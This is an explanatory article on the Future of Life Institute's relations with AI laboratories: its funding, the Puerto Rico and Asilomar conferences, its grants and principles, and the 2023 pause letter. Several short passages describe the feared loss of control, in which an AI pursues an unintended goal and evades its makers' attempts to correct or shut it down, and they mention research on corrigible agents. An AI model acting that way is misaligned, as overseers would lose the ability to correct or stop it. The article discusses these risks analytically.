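# The Future of Life Institute and the AI companies: from shared conferences to public accusation

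## The Future of Life Institute and the AI companies it deals with

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, mainly artificial intelligence (AI). It gives grants, lobbies governments, runs public campaigns and holds conferences. In its early years, people from the leading AI laboratories attended those conferences and signed its open letters. FLI now accuses the same laboratories, and newer ones, of racing towards machines that nobody will be able to control.

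Five people founded FLI in 2014: Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT; Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype; Meia Chita-Tegmark, later a postdoctoral scholar at Tufts University; and Victoria Krakovna, later a researcher at the AI laboratory DeepMind. The same five make up the whole board today. FLI's *Our people* page lists Tegmark as founder and chair and Aguirre as president and chief executive.

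Volunteers ran the organisation at first, coordinated by Krakovna, according to the Future of Life Institute's *About us*. By May 2026 FLI's website listed 38 staff, 20 of whom worked on policy. Their job titles include litigation strategist, AI safety investigator and "Labor Outreach and Coalition Builder", which one would expect at a campaigning group more than at an organisation that hosts research meetings. FLI has offices in California, Washington, Brussels and London.

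The Future of Life Institute has never worked only on AI. *Our history* also covers its support for the 2017 United Nations treaty banning nuclear weapons and *Slaughterbots*, a short film about autonomous weapons from the same year. But AI now takes up most of its effort, and in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* it asks for safety standards for AI companies like those that airlines and drug makers already face.

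### Money

FLI was tiny for its first seven years. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a compilation of its tax returns, puts its contributions from 2014 to 2020 at about $13.5 million, and FLI reported no salaries through 2020. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, pledged $10 million for a research grant programme in January 2015. If he paid all of that through FLI, he supplied roughly three quarters of its contributions before 2021.

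Tallinn's share is harder to estimate because FLI names him as a past donor but gives no amount. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, records about $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a vehicle for much of Tallinn's giving, and $1.9 million from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy lists general-support grants of $100,000 to $250,000 a year between 2017 and 2020, which were substantial for an organisation that spent $469,000 in 2020.

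In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave FLI cryptocurrency that made up nearly all of the $670.5 million in contributions it reported that year. That figure overstates what FLI got, because FLI records gifts at their market value on receipt, according to its *Financial Statements* for 2025, and crypto tokens can lose value quickly once a holder tries to sell them in bulk. FLI reported losses on asset sales of $123.6 million in 2021 and another $90 million in 2022. If only the first loss fell on Buterin's tokens, the gift brought in up to about $547 million; if both did, about $457 million. The tax figures don't show which, but half a billion dollars is a reasonable estimate.

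FLI's own accounts now hold very little of that. It reported $379 million in expenses for 2022, compared with about $16 million in each of 2021 and 2023, and its net assets fell from $537 million to under $12 million. In 2025 a single donor supplied 99% of its revenue. The accounts for that year show $45.2 million in grants from the Lightcone Foundation, a related nonprofit with Aguirre on its board. FLI says publicly that it covers its costs from "funds functioning as an endowment". The most likely explanation is that FLI moved most of Buterin's money to related bodies in 2022 and draws it back year by year, though the 2025 accounts don't trace Lightcone's money to him.

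This arrangement frees FLI from needing anyone's approval to keep going. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* mentions more than 1,800 donations since FLI's founding and an aim to diversify its funding. Yet by its own account, individual and new donors gave it only $85,000 in 2024, when it spent $17 million. Because FLI does not depend on companies or small gifts, neither companies nor a membership can punish it by withdrawing support. FLI says that Buterin attached no conditions and has no formal or informal role in its decisions.

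The money has also let the organization work on a larger scale. FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025, about a hundred times its 2020 budget. That included $26.7 million in grants to other charities and $5.8 million for media and outreach, roughly three times the previous year's outreach spending.

FLI refuses donations from large technology companies and from companies that seek to build artificial general intelligence. An earlier version of Future of Life Institute's *Finances*, with figures for 2024, stated the rule in those general terms. The current version also names Anthropic and "Elon Musk's SpaceXAI" as excluded, although Musk was FLI's first large donor. FLI is still associated with his early gift, and OpenAI later suspected that he was behind some of its nonprofit critics.

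The rule covers companies but not, as worded, people who work for them or invest in them. FLI's board includes both. Krakovna took her post at DeepMind, and Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. FLI is therefore more separate from the companies in its funding than in its board membership. In response to the concern about Tallinn, FLI says that he has one vote in five and is subject to the same conflict-of-interest policy as every other director, which is a reasonable safeguard against one man steering the organisation.

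### The companies

FLI held its first conference in Puerto Rico on 2 to 5 January 2015. *AI Conference* (Galef, 2015) described the guests as leading AI builders from academia and industry, and experts in economics, law and ethics. Most of the companies FLI now argues with did not yet exist.

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014, and he still leads it, as Google DeepMind. Facebook (now Meta), led by its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opened an AI research laboratory in 2013.

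Sam Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as a nonprofit in December 2015, eleven months after the conference. Altman now runs it. In 2021, Dario Amodei left OpenAI with his sister Daniela and several colleagues to start Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He is now its chief executive. Musk, who had broken with OpenAI by then, started xAI (called SpaceXAI on FLI's finance page) in 2023.

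Part of the industry therefore grew out of the circle that FLI had gathered. *2015*, a review of the year for FLI's newsletter, mentions a dinner in San Francisco in June 2015 at which Ilya Sutskever spoke (Conn, 2015). Six months later he co-founded OpenAI. Musk paid for FLI's first grants and then helped start two of the companies it criticises.

### The terms of the argument

Frontier developers, or simply laboratories, are the companies that build the most capable general AI models. Most of them say they aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work.

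AGI could lead to superintelligence because AI research is cognitive work. An AGI could do the job of the people who built it, and thousands of copies could work at once. If those copies design a better system, and that system designs a better one still, the process is called recursive self-improvement. FLI fears that this process could lead from AGI to superintelligence faster than anyone could test the results.

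The institute most fears loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. This could happen without malice if a system pursued a goal its makers did not intend and was capable enough to get around their attempts to change it or switch it off.

Each step is open to dispute. The loop may run slowly, because experiments need chips, electricity and time however clever the researcher is. Control may also turn out to be an ordinary engineering problem, with methods that improve along with the systems. Many people at the laboratories nonetheless accept that the danger is real. FLI and several of the executives it attacks agree on much of what could go wrong, but disagree about whether a company that believes this should be building the systems at all.

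### Telling partnership from opposition

It is hard to say when FLI and the companies fell out, because an organisation can criticise a company while still inviting its staff to workshops. Four observable signs help: whether company leaders take part in FLI's activities, where its money comes from, whom it addresses its demands to, and what it says about the companies' motives.

In 2015 people from AI companies took part freely in FLI's work. FLI organised a workshop at Google in June, and in July Hassabis and Yann LeCun, then the head of Facebook's AI research, signed its open letter for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, as Conn records. These signatures are limited evidence of partnership, because neither man's laboratory made its living from weapons and signing required little sacrifice. A leader who signs something that would slow his own company gives far stronger evidence. The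 signer's rank also matters, since a member of OpenAI's technical staff signed FLI's 2025 statement against superintelligence and nobody would take his signature for OpenAI's position.

Funding is weaker evidence of FLI's relations with AI companies than it looks. A group that takes no company money may still work closely with companies, and in 2015 FLI lived mostly on a gift from a man who later co-founded an AI laboratory. Buterin's gift probably explains the size of FLI's later campaigns better than it explains their direction, because FLI had opposed industry lobbying before receiving it. In June 2020, a year before the gift and with an annual income of less than half a million dollars, FLI published a letter urging the European Commission to stand firm against industry lobbying, according to its own timeline.

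That letter also shows why it matters whom FLI addresses. FLI's first open letter, in January 2015, asked scientists for research to make AI robust and beneficial, which they could do without giving anything up. Demanding that companies change course assumes that they can, and perhaps that they might be willing to. When FLI goes to a legislature instead, it has concluded that asking is not enough. This doesn't necessarily mean that it thinks badly of the people in charge. In a race to the bottom, where each company cuts safety because its rivals do, even a well-meaning executive may be unable to slow down alone, and might welcome a law that binds everyone.

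The last sign, what FLI says about motives, therefore matters a good deal. FLI could call a company mistaken, trapped by competition, reckless or dishonest. These charges differ greatly, and only the last makes cooperation nearly impossible. FLI's website shows some of this range. In May 2026 its staff page still said that the way to a safer future was "not to impede the development of this new technology" but to support safety research. Its FAQs describe "unchecked and reckless AI development" that ranges from harm to children today to uncontrollable superintelligence in the future. Any laboratory head could have signed the older staff-page passage in 2015, but none of them would sign the newer FAQ passage.

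The cases overlap in time, and the fights over legislation run alongside nearly all the others.

| Date | Case | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | Puerto Rico and Asilomar conferences | FLI brought laboratory leaders and researchers together to discuss research aims and principles |
| March 2023 | The pause letter | FLI asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months |
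| 2023 onwards | The "suicide race" | Tegmark argued that the winner of a race to AGI would lose too, because nobody would control the result |
| 2021–2026 | Legislation | FLI pressed for binding rules in Europe and the United States, and companies lobbied against several of them |
| 2024–2026 | AI Safety Index | FLI recruited outside experts to grade the companies on safety |
| 2025–2026 | Campaigns without the companies | FLI sought public support for a ban on superintelligence, and OpenAI sent subpoenas to nonprofit critics |
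| 2026 | Anthropic | FLI and Anthropic found common ground on slowing down, and clashed in public |

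## The Puerto Rico and Asilomar conferences, 2015 to 2019

From 2015 to 2019, FLI's partnership with the AI companies consisted of three conferences, an open letter, a round of research grants and a list of 23 principles. FLI asked company leaders for their time, names and opinions, but did not ask them to stop or delay anything.

One of the two ideas behind this was that AI safety had to become respectable among the people who build AI. A researcher who raised the subject in 2015 could easily come across as an enemy of the field. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) complained in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* that people had called their research agenda "anti-AI". The founders of DeepMind had put their names to the agenda, which made that charge harder to make.

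The other idea was that trust among the people building AI could prevent a race to the bottom. If the people in charge know each other and have publicly agreed on some rules, each has a little less to fear from being careful. FLI was open about the first idea, but the second appears mainly in the wording of the 2017 principles, and FLI seems to have assumed it more than argued for it.

### Puerto Rico, 2015

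About 80 people attended the conference in San Juan in January 2015. Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists an eleven-member scientific organising committee, five of whom worked for companies: Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the founders of DeepMind; Peter Norvig, director of research at Google; and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Google owned DeepMind, so four of the eleven worked for the same group. The other six were academics, including Tegmark and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who wrote the field's standard textbook with Norvig. Although company employees helped plan the meeting, the money and organisational support came from Tallinn, FLI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge research centre that Tallinn co-founded.

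The sessions covered jobs, law, the route to human-level AI and the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI repeatedly improves itself and very quickly becomes superintelligent. Hassabis spoke about how and when human-level AI might arrive. Musk and Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, spoke in the session on the intelligence explosion. The panel that followed included Legg and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep superintelligent systems under control. Google's general counsel, Kent Walker, joined the panel on law. After lunch, the guests had more than two hours for free time and group discussions on the beach.

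FLI barred journalists and applied the Chatham House Rule, which normally lets guests repeat what they heard as long as they don't say who said it. FLI also promised that nobody would share a guest's talk or remarks without permission. It said it wanted "candid and constructive discussions". Most of the speakers later put their talks online, according to FLI's notice of the event.

The conference's main product was an open letter with a list of research priorities attached. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford, credited the first drafts to Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, one of its researchers. The companies had some influence on the longer document, *Research Priorities*, which acknowledges "valuable feedback" from Hassabis and Horvitz, among others. At the end of the year, *AI Magazine* printed the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial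 Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015), with ten named authors, including Horvitz and all three DeepMind founders. Those are the first ten names on FLI's list of prominent signatories, in the same order, so the byline is poor evidence that the executives wrote any of the letter.

The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) recommended more research on making AI systems reliable and useful to society, in economics, law and philosophy as well as computer science. It gave the technical aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It did not suggest that anyone slow down, and it described commercial investment in AI as a "virtuous cycle", in which small improvements in performance are worth large sums of money and so attract more investment in research. The institute later described much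 the same process as a race.

The letter's demands were modest, so it is not surprising that people at the companies signed it. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported more than 70 signatures from scientists and safety researchers by 11 January, including those of the three DeepMind founders and about six other Google employees. FLI's fuller list includes Yann LeCun of Facebook; Geoffrey Hinton, who divided his time between Google and the University of Toronto; Ilya Sutskever, then at Google; and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Thousands of others also signed.

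For FLI's purposes, who signed mattered more than how many did. People who already worried about superintelligence noticed this at the time. In the comments on the LessWrong forum post *Research Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, one reader was impressed that the organisers had won over the "Big Three" of deep learning: Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. Frontier models now rely on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, so nobody could accuse these scientists of misunderstanding the technology.

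### Musk's grants

Musk gave the same reason for his $10 million donation. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", he said in the announcement, which Robohub reproduced on 15 January in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015). He said he agreed with them and would pay for research. Most of the money was for technical work and the rest for fields such as economics, law and policy, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER advisor Elon Musk funds $10M research programme on safe and beneficial* (2015).

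FLI invited proposals within weeks. About 300 teams applied for a total of roughly $100 million (Future of Life Institute, *AI grant results*, 2015). Expert reviewers picked about the strongest quarter to write full proposals by mid-May, and a panel met in late June to choose the winners. On 1 July FLI announced 37 winners, about one applicant in eight. Kumar put the awards at about $7 million and said that FLI would keep the remaining $4 million for whichever areas turned out most promising (*New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, 2015). FLI's later record, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives the total as $6.5 million.

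Open Philanthropy, then a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell, contributed $1,186,000 of this. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that FLI had set aside $6 million of Musk's gift for the first round, but Musk required it to spend the money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. Funding one-year projects would therefore leave part of the later years' money unused. Open Philanthropy's grant removed that problem and paid for proposals that FLI would otherwise have turned down. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, helped review the first-round applications; by 2026 he was running Anthropic, which was in open dispute with FLI.

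The largest award, $1.5 million, went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre for AI policy. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, reported a much smaller award of $49,310 for her AI forecasting project, enough to help pay one part-time researcher for a year. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University received money to work on AI systems that explain their decisions. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, then president of the main American association of AI researchers, planned to study how a system could recognise situations its designers never expected. Heather Roff received $136,000 to study human control of AI weapons, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*.

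A few projects directly addressed loss of control. One team proposed simple mathematical models of a "corrigible" agent, meaning one that doesn't resist when its programmers try to correct mistakes in its goals. This is hard because a system with almost any goal has a reason to prevent people from changing that goal. Three other projects studied how a machine could learn what people want by watching what they do, since nobody knows how to write down human preferences in full.

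GiveWell judged the panel's decisions sound and the applicants impressive, but it found that some strong proposals from leading institutions had dropped out between the rounds, perhaps because FLI had told finalists that requests under $100,000 stood a better chance. This may partly explain why deep learning was "somewhat under-represented" among the winners. FLI's first grants therefore did relatively little for the safety of the kind of system that the companies later built.

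The grants also involved a very small circle of people. Dewey, who had helped draft the research priorities, was heavily involved in running the competition while working at the Future of Humanity Institute. University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research on safe and beneficial* (2015) announced that the institute shared the largest award with Tallinn's Cambridge centre. By 2017 Dewey was running Open Philanthropy's grants for technical research on AI risk. GiveWell published a long list of its staff's friendships and past jobs with applicants. The same people often designed the partnership, paid for it and benefited from it. Some overlap was inevitable in a field with so few specialists, and it does not show that the panel chose badly.

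### Asilomar, 2017

Two years later, FLI held a second conference, at Asilomar on the California coast, from 5 to 8 January. It followed a two-day workshop for FLI's grant recipients. IIIM, an Icelandic research institute whose director attended, described the participants as a "select group" of 150.

The companies sent more senior people than before. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists Google co-founder Larry Page, Eric Schmidt, the chairman of Google's parent company, and all three DeepMind founders. LeCun came from Facebook, Andrew Ng from the Chinese search company Baidu, Tom Gruber from Apple, and Altman, Musk, Sutskever and Amodei from OpenAI, then a year old. The list does not include Zuckerberg. The sponsors included Musk, Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, but again no AI company.

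Some of the later adversaries had modest jobs then. The Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees Beneficial AI 2017* (2017) lists Amodei as a research scientist at OpenAI and Altman first as president of Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups. Amodei joined Yudkowsky on a "red-team" panel, whose task was to think of ways AGI could go wrong. Altman discussed law with Walker of Google and Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher who studied discrimination and due process in automated systems.

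The Asilomar conference produced the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. FLI described how they were drafted in *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). Its staff collected opinions from published reports on how society should manage AI and condensed them into a draft list. Before the conference, they surveyed the guests and revised the list based on their answers. At Asilomar, small groups reviewed the draft, added several principles and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one. FLI then asked all the participants which versions they supported and kept only principles that at least 90% of them backed.

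A threshold that high favours statements that hardly anyone objects to. If all 150 people answered the final survey, sixteen could have blocked a principle. The programme alone lists about twenty speakers from technology companies and AI laboratories, so company attendees could have blocked any principle they disliked. There is no evidence that they voted together, and they hardly needed to, because a principle that would have cost a laboratory money was unlikely to reach the final survey.

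Principle 5 of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which covers racing, reads in full: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." The principle before it calls for "cooperation, trust, and transparency" among researchers and developers. Together they are the clearest statement of FLI's hope that trust would restrain competition. They don't specify which standards apply or what a team should do if a rival stops cooperating. They also assume that several teams will be building powerful AI at once. The only race that the full list of principles rules out altogether is an arms race in autonomous weapons.

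Principle 22 is stricter. It requires "strict safety and control measures" for systems that improve or copy themselves, but doesn't specify who should impose them. Principle 23 allows superintelligence if people develop it for the benefit of all humanity, although FLI called for a ban on developing it in 2025.

More than 800 people soon signed the Asilomar AI Principles, including Hassabis and Musk, according to GeekWire. LeCun also signed. By 2023, 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others had signed, according to *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles*, a California Legislature resolution supporting the principles.

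Not everyone who signed the Asilomar principles agreed about the danger of AI. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed and then told FLI that one of them bothered him. It advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, and Weld read it as a hint that superhuman AI was close. He thought this was a distraction from job losses and from terrorists misusing the technology. FLI published his doubts alongside its announcement.

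### Closed doors

Both conferences could be criticised as private meetings at which the industry helped to write its own rules. Cade Metz of the *New York Times* (2018) called Asilomar a "private gathering". Even Ó hÉigeartaigh, a supporter who ran the Cambridge centre and had attended the Puerto Rico conference, wrote a month after it in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that "the public also needs to be represented" in decisions about AI.

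FLI replied that people speak more freely without reporters in the room, and press coverage gave it some grounds for caution. When Musk made his donation, Engadget's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI from going full Skynet* (2015) referred to the murderous computer from the *Terminator* films. A company scientist who admitted to some worry about AGI could expect similar coverage. Tegmark said in July 2015 that the *Terminator* scenario "distracts from the real issues".

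This is a good reason to keep journalists out of a discussion, but a weaker reason to let a hand-picked group decide what counts as the AI community's shared view. FLI became more open over time. It published nearly all the Asilomar talks, with the speakers' consent, and the guests included the head of the American Civil Liberties Union and a campaigner from Human Rights Watch. In Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse*, Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended, gave a different explanation for the difficulty, saying that the guests were trying to set standards for a field with "no cohesive identity".

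The principles support the charge that the meetings flattered the industry better than the guest list does. Principle 9 calls the designers and builders of advanced AI "stakeholders" in its moral consequences, with a responsibility and an opportunity to shape them. None of the principles would create a regulator for the companies. The closest is principle 8, under which a "competent human authority" could audit the explanations of AI systems used in court decisions. Bill Hibbard, who had been a guest in Puerto Rico and had signed the 2015 letter, found this much too narrow in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (2017). He argued that advanced AI would affect people in ways too complex and subtle for them to notice, so explanations after some harm, or in court, would not be enough. He wanted openness about what advanced systems are for and how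 they work, which would have been a much harder promise for a company with trade secrets to make than anything in the principles.

The organisers told supporters in the *FLI January 2017 Newsletter* (2017) that they had found the conference "extraordinarily inspiring".

### Puerto Rico again, 2019

The third conference, in January 2019, dealt only with AGI. OpenAI and DeepMind sent many researchers, and the Chinese internet company Tencent sent two speakers. The Future of Life Institute's *Beneficial AGI Participants* (2019) lists Daniela Amodei, who managed a language team and the personnel department at OpenAI. But the programme in *Beneficial AGI 2019* (Gronlund, 2019) includes no head of a leading AI laboratory. FLI's founders and staff organised the event themselves, without the kind of outside committee on which Hassabis, Horvitz and Norvig had sat.

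At Asilomar, FLI had used a survey to find statements that nearly everyone could accept, but in 2019 it used one to find the questions on which participants disagreed most, and built panels around them. The first was "Should we build superintelligence?" On another panel, people from DeepMind and Tencent discussed where companies might cooperate, after a talk by Ó hÉigeartaigh on racing and cooperation. On the last morning, everyone voted on which actions to prioritize.

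These questions were harder than those of 2017, and FLI put them to people with less power to act on the answers. The company heads may have been absent because they were busier, because they saw less to gain from a third meeting, or because FLI wanted specialists for a more technical programme. Their absence is not enough to show that relations had already soured.

The 2019 conference was very probably the last of its kind. The newest conference posts on the Future of Life Institute's events page are about a summit in California in March 2019, which charged $495 tuition. FLI still brings people together, but increasingly they come from governments. In September 2026 it reported on a forum in New York that it had sponsored with six governments and several international bodies. Ministers and United Nations officials at the forum called for treaty talks on autonomous weapons.

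### What the meetings changed

The grants are the easiest result to defend. GiveWell called them the first to seek out mainstream academic work on AI safety, and they paid for 37 projects that had few other possible funders. The grants were small, averaging about $190,000 for up to three years' work, and GiveWell thought it fairly likely that some of the projects would have been funded anyway. But early grants can bring people into a field. Paul Christiano, who led one of the projects on learning human values, took a research job at OpenAI in January 2017. FLI's money helped train the companies' own safety researchers, as a partnership of this kind should.

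It is harder to say how far FLI changed minds. Conn wrote at the end of 2015 that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before Puerto Rico, and that "essentially everyone" there had signed the letter by the end. But this is FLI's account of its own event, and the guests had chosen to spend a weekend on the subject. Horvitz, for example, already took it seriously, having co-chaired a panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008 and 2009. The letter probably did more for researchers who had not attended, who could now cite Hinton or Norvig if a colleague ridiculed them. California's legislature endorsed the Asilomar Principles without a dissenting vote in August 2018, according to Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018). The principles were by then respectable enough for politicians to support, though the endorsement placed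 no duties on any company.

Personal contact did not prevent competition. Hassabis, Musk and Sutskever were all in San Juan in January 2015. By December, Musk and Sutskever had helped found OpenAI, a direct rival to Hassabis's laboratory. Four years after Asilomar, Amodei left OpenAI and started another rival. This does not show that the conferences led to the companies, since the founders had other ways to meet. But if acquaintance and shared concern were enough to hold back a race, they should have done so in this group. Several of its members seem to have concluded instead that the safest course was to build AGI themselves. The Asilomar guest who mattered most to FLI's own future may have been Vitalik Buterin, who gave it cryptocurrency four years later.

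Neither document was binding. The 2015 letter recommended research. The principles say what developers "should" do, but no body checks compliance and there is no penalty for ignoring them. The signatures were also personal, so Hassabis's did not commit Google. Above all, the principles gave laboratories no way to check whether their competitors were following them. Two executives could leave Asilomar intending to cooperate and, a year later, suspect each other of cutting safety tests. Trust without verification is most useful when little is at stake, and it is harder to maintain when a rival seems to be getting ahead.

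FLI had reasons to settle for this. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in 2015 that most experts thought human-level AI was "decades away at least". With that much time, it made sense to begin with research and good relations and leave rules for later. Binding rules also had little support among FLI's allies. GiveWell listed "counterproductive regulation" among the risks of merely funding AI safety research. And a demand for legal limits in 2015 would probably have kept Google's people away. By 2019 FLI had a set of promises signed by some of the most important people in the industry, and it quoted those promises in 2023 when it asked the laboratories to pause.

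## The 2023 letter asking laboratories to pause

In March 2023 FLI publicly asked the AI laboratories to pause work that was central to their business, and none of the leading ones agreed. FLI had already criticised the industry's lobbying in Brussels, but this was its first public break with the executives who had attended its conferences.

Aguirre, who helped draft the letter, described what had changed since the friendly meeting in Puerto Rico: "What there wasn't then was giant companies competing with one another" (Brustein, 2023, *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question*). By March 2023 several were competing. OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months earlier and had just followed it with GPT-4, a large language model, which is a system that learns to produce text from huge quantities of it. GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam in one of OpenAI's own tests, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI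 CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023). Microsoft and Google had their own chatbots.

The technology had also arrived earlier than expected. In *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, Tegmark told Albergotti (2023) that three years before, most experts had thought such abilities were decades away.

### What FLI asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on "all AI labs" to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Training is the long, expensive computation in which a model learns from data. Companies could keep selling and refining their existing systems. FLI wanted a public, verifiable pause that included "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange one quickly, FLI wrote, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium".

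FLI proposed that laboratories and independent experts use the pause to write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. The rules were meant to ensure that systems following them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". FLI also wanted governments to set up AI regulators, track large computing facilities, fund safety research and make developers liable for harm.

The request was addressed to every laboratory but affected very few. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause*, published on 31 March 2023, said that only "a very small pool of actors" could train such systems.

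FLI accused the AI companies of an "out-of-control race" to build "digital minds" that nobody, "not even their creators", could understand, predict or reliably control. It said that decisions about such systems "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". The Asilomar Principles had called the builders of advanced AI "stakeholders", but FLI now thought they had too much say. In the letter, FLI objected to the speed of the race and the lack of planning, but it named no executive and accused nobody of greed or dishonesty.

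FLI supported its complaint about racing with two earlier texts, including an Asilomar principle that people should plan for advanced AI "with commensurate care and resources". FLI said this planning was "not happening". It did not quote the principle against cutting corners on safety, although that principle fits the complaint much better.

The other text was OpenAI's recent statement on AGI. OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced projects to agree to limit the growth of the computing power they used. FLI replied: "We agree. That point is now." This overstated what OpenAI had conceded, since a limit on growth still lets each model be larger than the last, and FLI wanted the growth to stop. But OpenAI had accepted in writing that laboratories might one day need to agree on limits, so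 it could hardly call the idea absurd. It could still object to the timing and details, as Altman later did.

Kahn (2023) pointed out on 29 March, in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, that FLI had not defined "more powerful" or explained how anyone would verify a pause. FLI partly addressed the first omission in its FAQs. It said most researchers treat total training computation as a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to every training run above some threshold.

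The length of the pause was a bigger problem. Some people feared that other countries would catch up, and FLI answered that six months was too short for that. But on the same page it admitted that the safety and governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". If laboratories could resume only once their systems were safe beyond a reasonable doubt, the pause might have lasted for years, because nobody knew how to show that about a system like GPT-4. Tegmark confirmed this reading in September, when he said that work on stronger models had to stop until they could meet agreed safety standards. A company that read the letter closely had good reason to think it was being asked to pause for much longer than six months.

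FLI's precedent for a voluntary pause was the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. Biologists had halted certain experiments because of possible hazards, then met to decide which ones to prohibit and how to resume the rest safely. But those biologists worked mostly in universities, and none of them risked losing a market worth billions to a colleague who continued.

### Who signed

More than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March, when the press reported the letter, and the count on FLI's website later reached 31,810. Someone had shared the text on social media before the embargo ended, and pranksters added the names of people who had not signed. FLI said that it then improved its checks and that the names at the top of the list were genuine.

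The best-known signatories were Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Two heads of AI companies also signed: Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, which helped create the image generator Stable Diffusion, and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, a small laboratory. Neither company was a serious rival to OpenAI in large language models, so a pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4 would have done them little harm and might have given them time to catch up. FLI counted more than 1,800 chief executives among its early signatories, but hardly any of them ran companies that were training models the pause would have covered.

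Many people signed the letter, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who could have carried out the request, did not, though Hassabis of Google DeepMind had signed both the 2015 letter and the Asilomar Principles.

### The replies

OpenAI, Microsoft and Google made no comment at first. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, answered within days on the podcast *Hard Fork*. He called the matter "sort of a collective action problem" and guessed that FLI had meant the letter as "a conversation starter", according to Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*. FLI had also described a race in which nobody could risk stopping alone, and Pichai had more power than almost anyone to change that. There is no sign that he offered to pause if OpenAI did the same. DeepMind apparently made no public reply of its own.

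Anthropic responded politely but did not commit itself to supporting or opposing the pause. Its spokesman told Kahn that it was "helpful that people are beginning to debate different approaches" to safety, and referred him to an article the company had already published.

Andrew Ng, who had attended Asilomar for Baidu and now ran Landing AI, wrote on Twitter that the moratorium was "a terrible idea". He pointed to useful applications in education, health care and food. He also said that a pause was unrealistic unless governments enforced it, and that for governments to halt technologies they did not understand would be anti-competitive and set a terrible precedent. FLI had partly conceded the point about enforcement by asking governments to step in if the laboratories failed to agree. Ng and FLI disagreed about whether a government should ever do this. Ng's case depends on how dangerous the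 next models were likely to be, because a moratorium would have delayed useful products for no benefit if the danger was small.

Altman replied on 13 April, speaking by video to an audience at MIT. "The letter is missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause," he said, SiliconANGLE reported. He added that an earlier version had claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5: "We are not and won't for some time." He said this made the letter "sort of silly", a remark that Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says There’s No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet* also reported. The published letter does not mention GPT-5, so the claim had been removed if an earlier version made it.

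Business Insider quotes Altman as agreeing with "parts of the thrust" of the letter, and he said that safety standards had to rise as systems became more capable. He also said that OpenAI had spent more than six months studying GPT-4 between the end of its training and its release. OpenAI had delayed the release of a finished model to test it, whereas FLI was asking laboratories not to start on the next one.

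Altman's best technical point was that FLI had left out what OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4, which he said raised "all sorts of safety issues". The company had just introduced plugins that let the model look things up on the internet and take actions for a user. Such additions can make a system more useful and more dangerous without a new training run, so a ban on larger training runs would not have covered them. This is an argument for a broader pause, which Altman did not propose.

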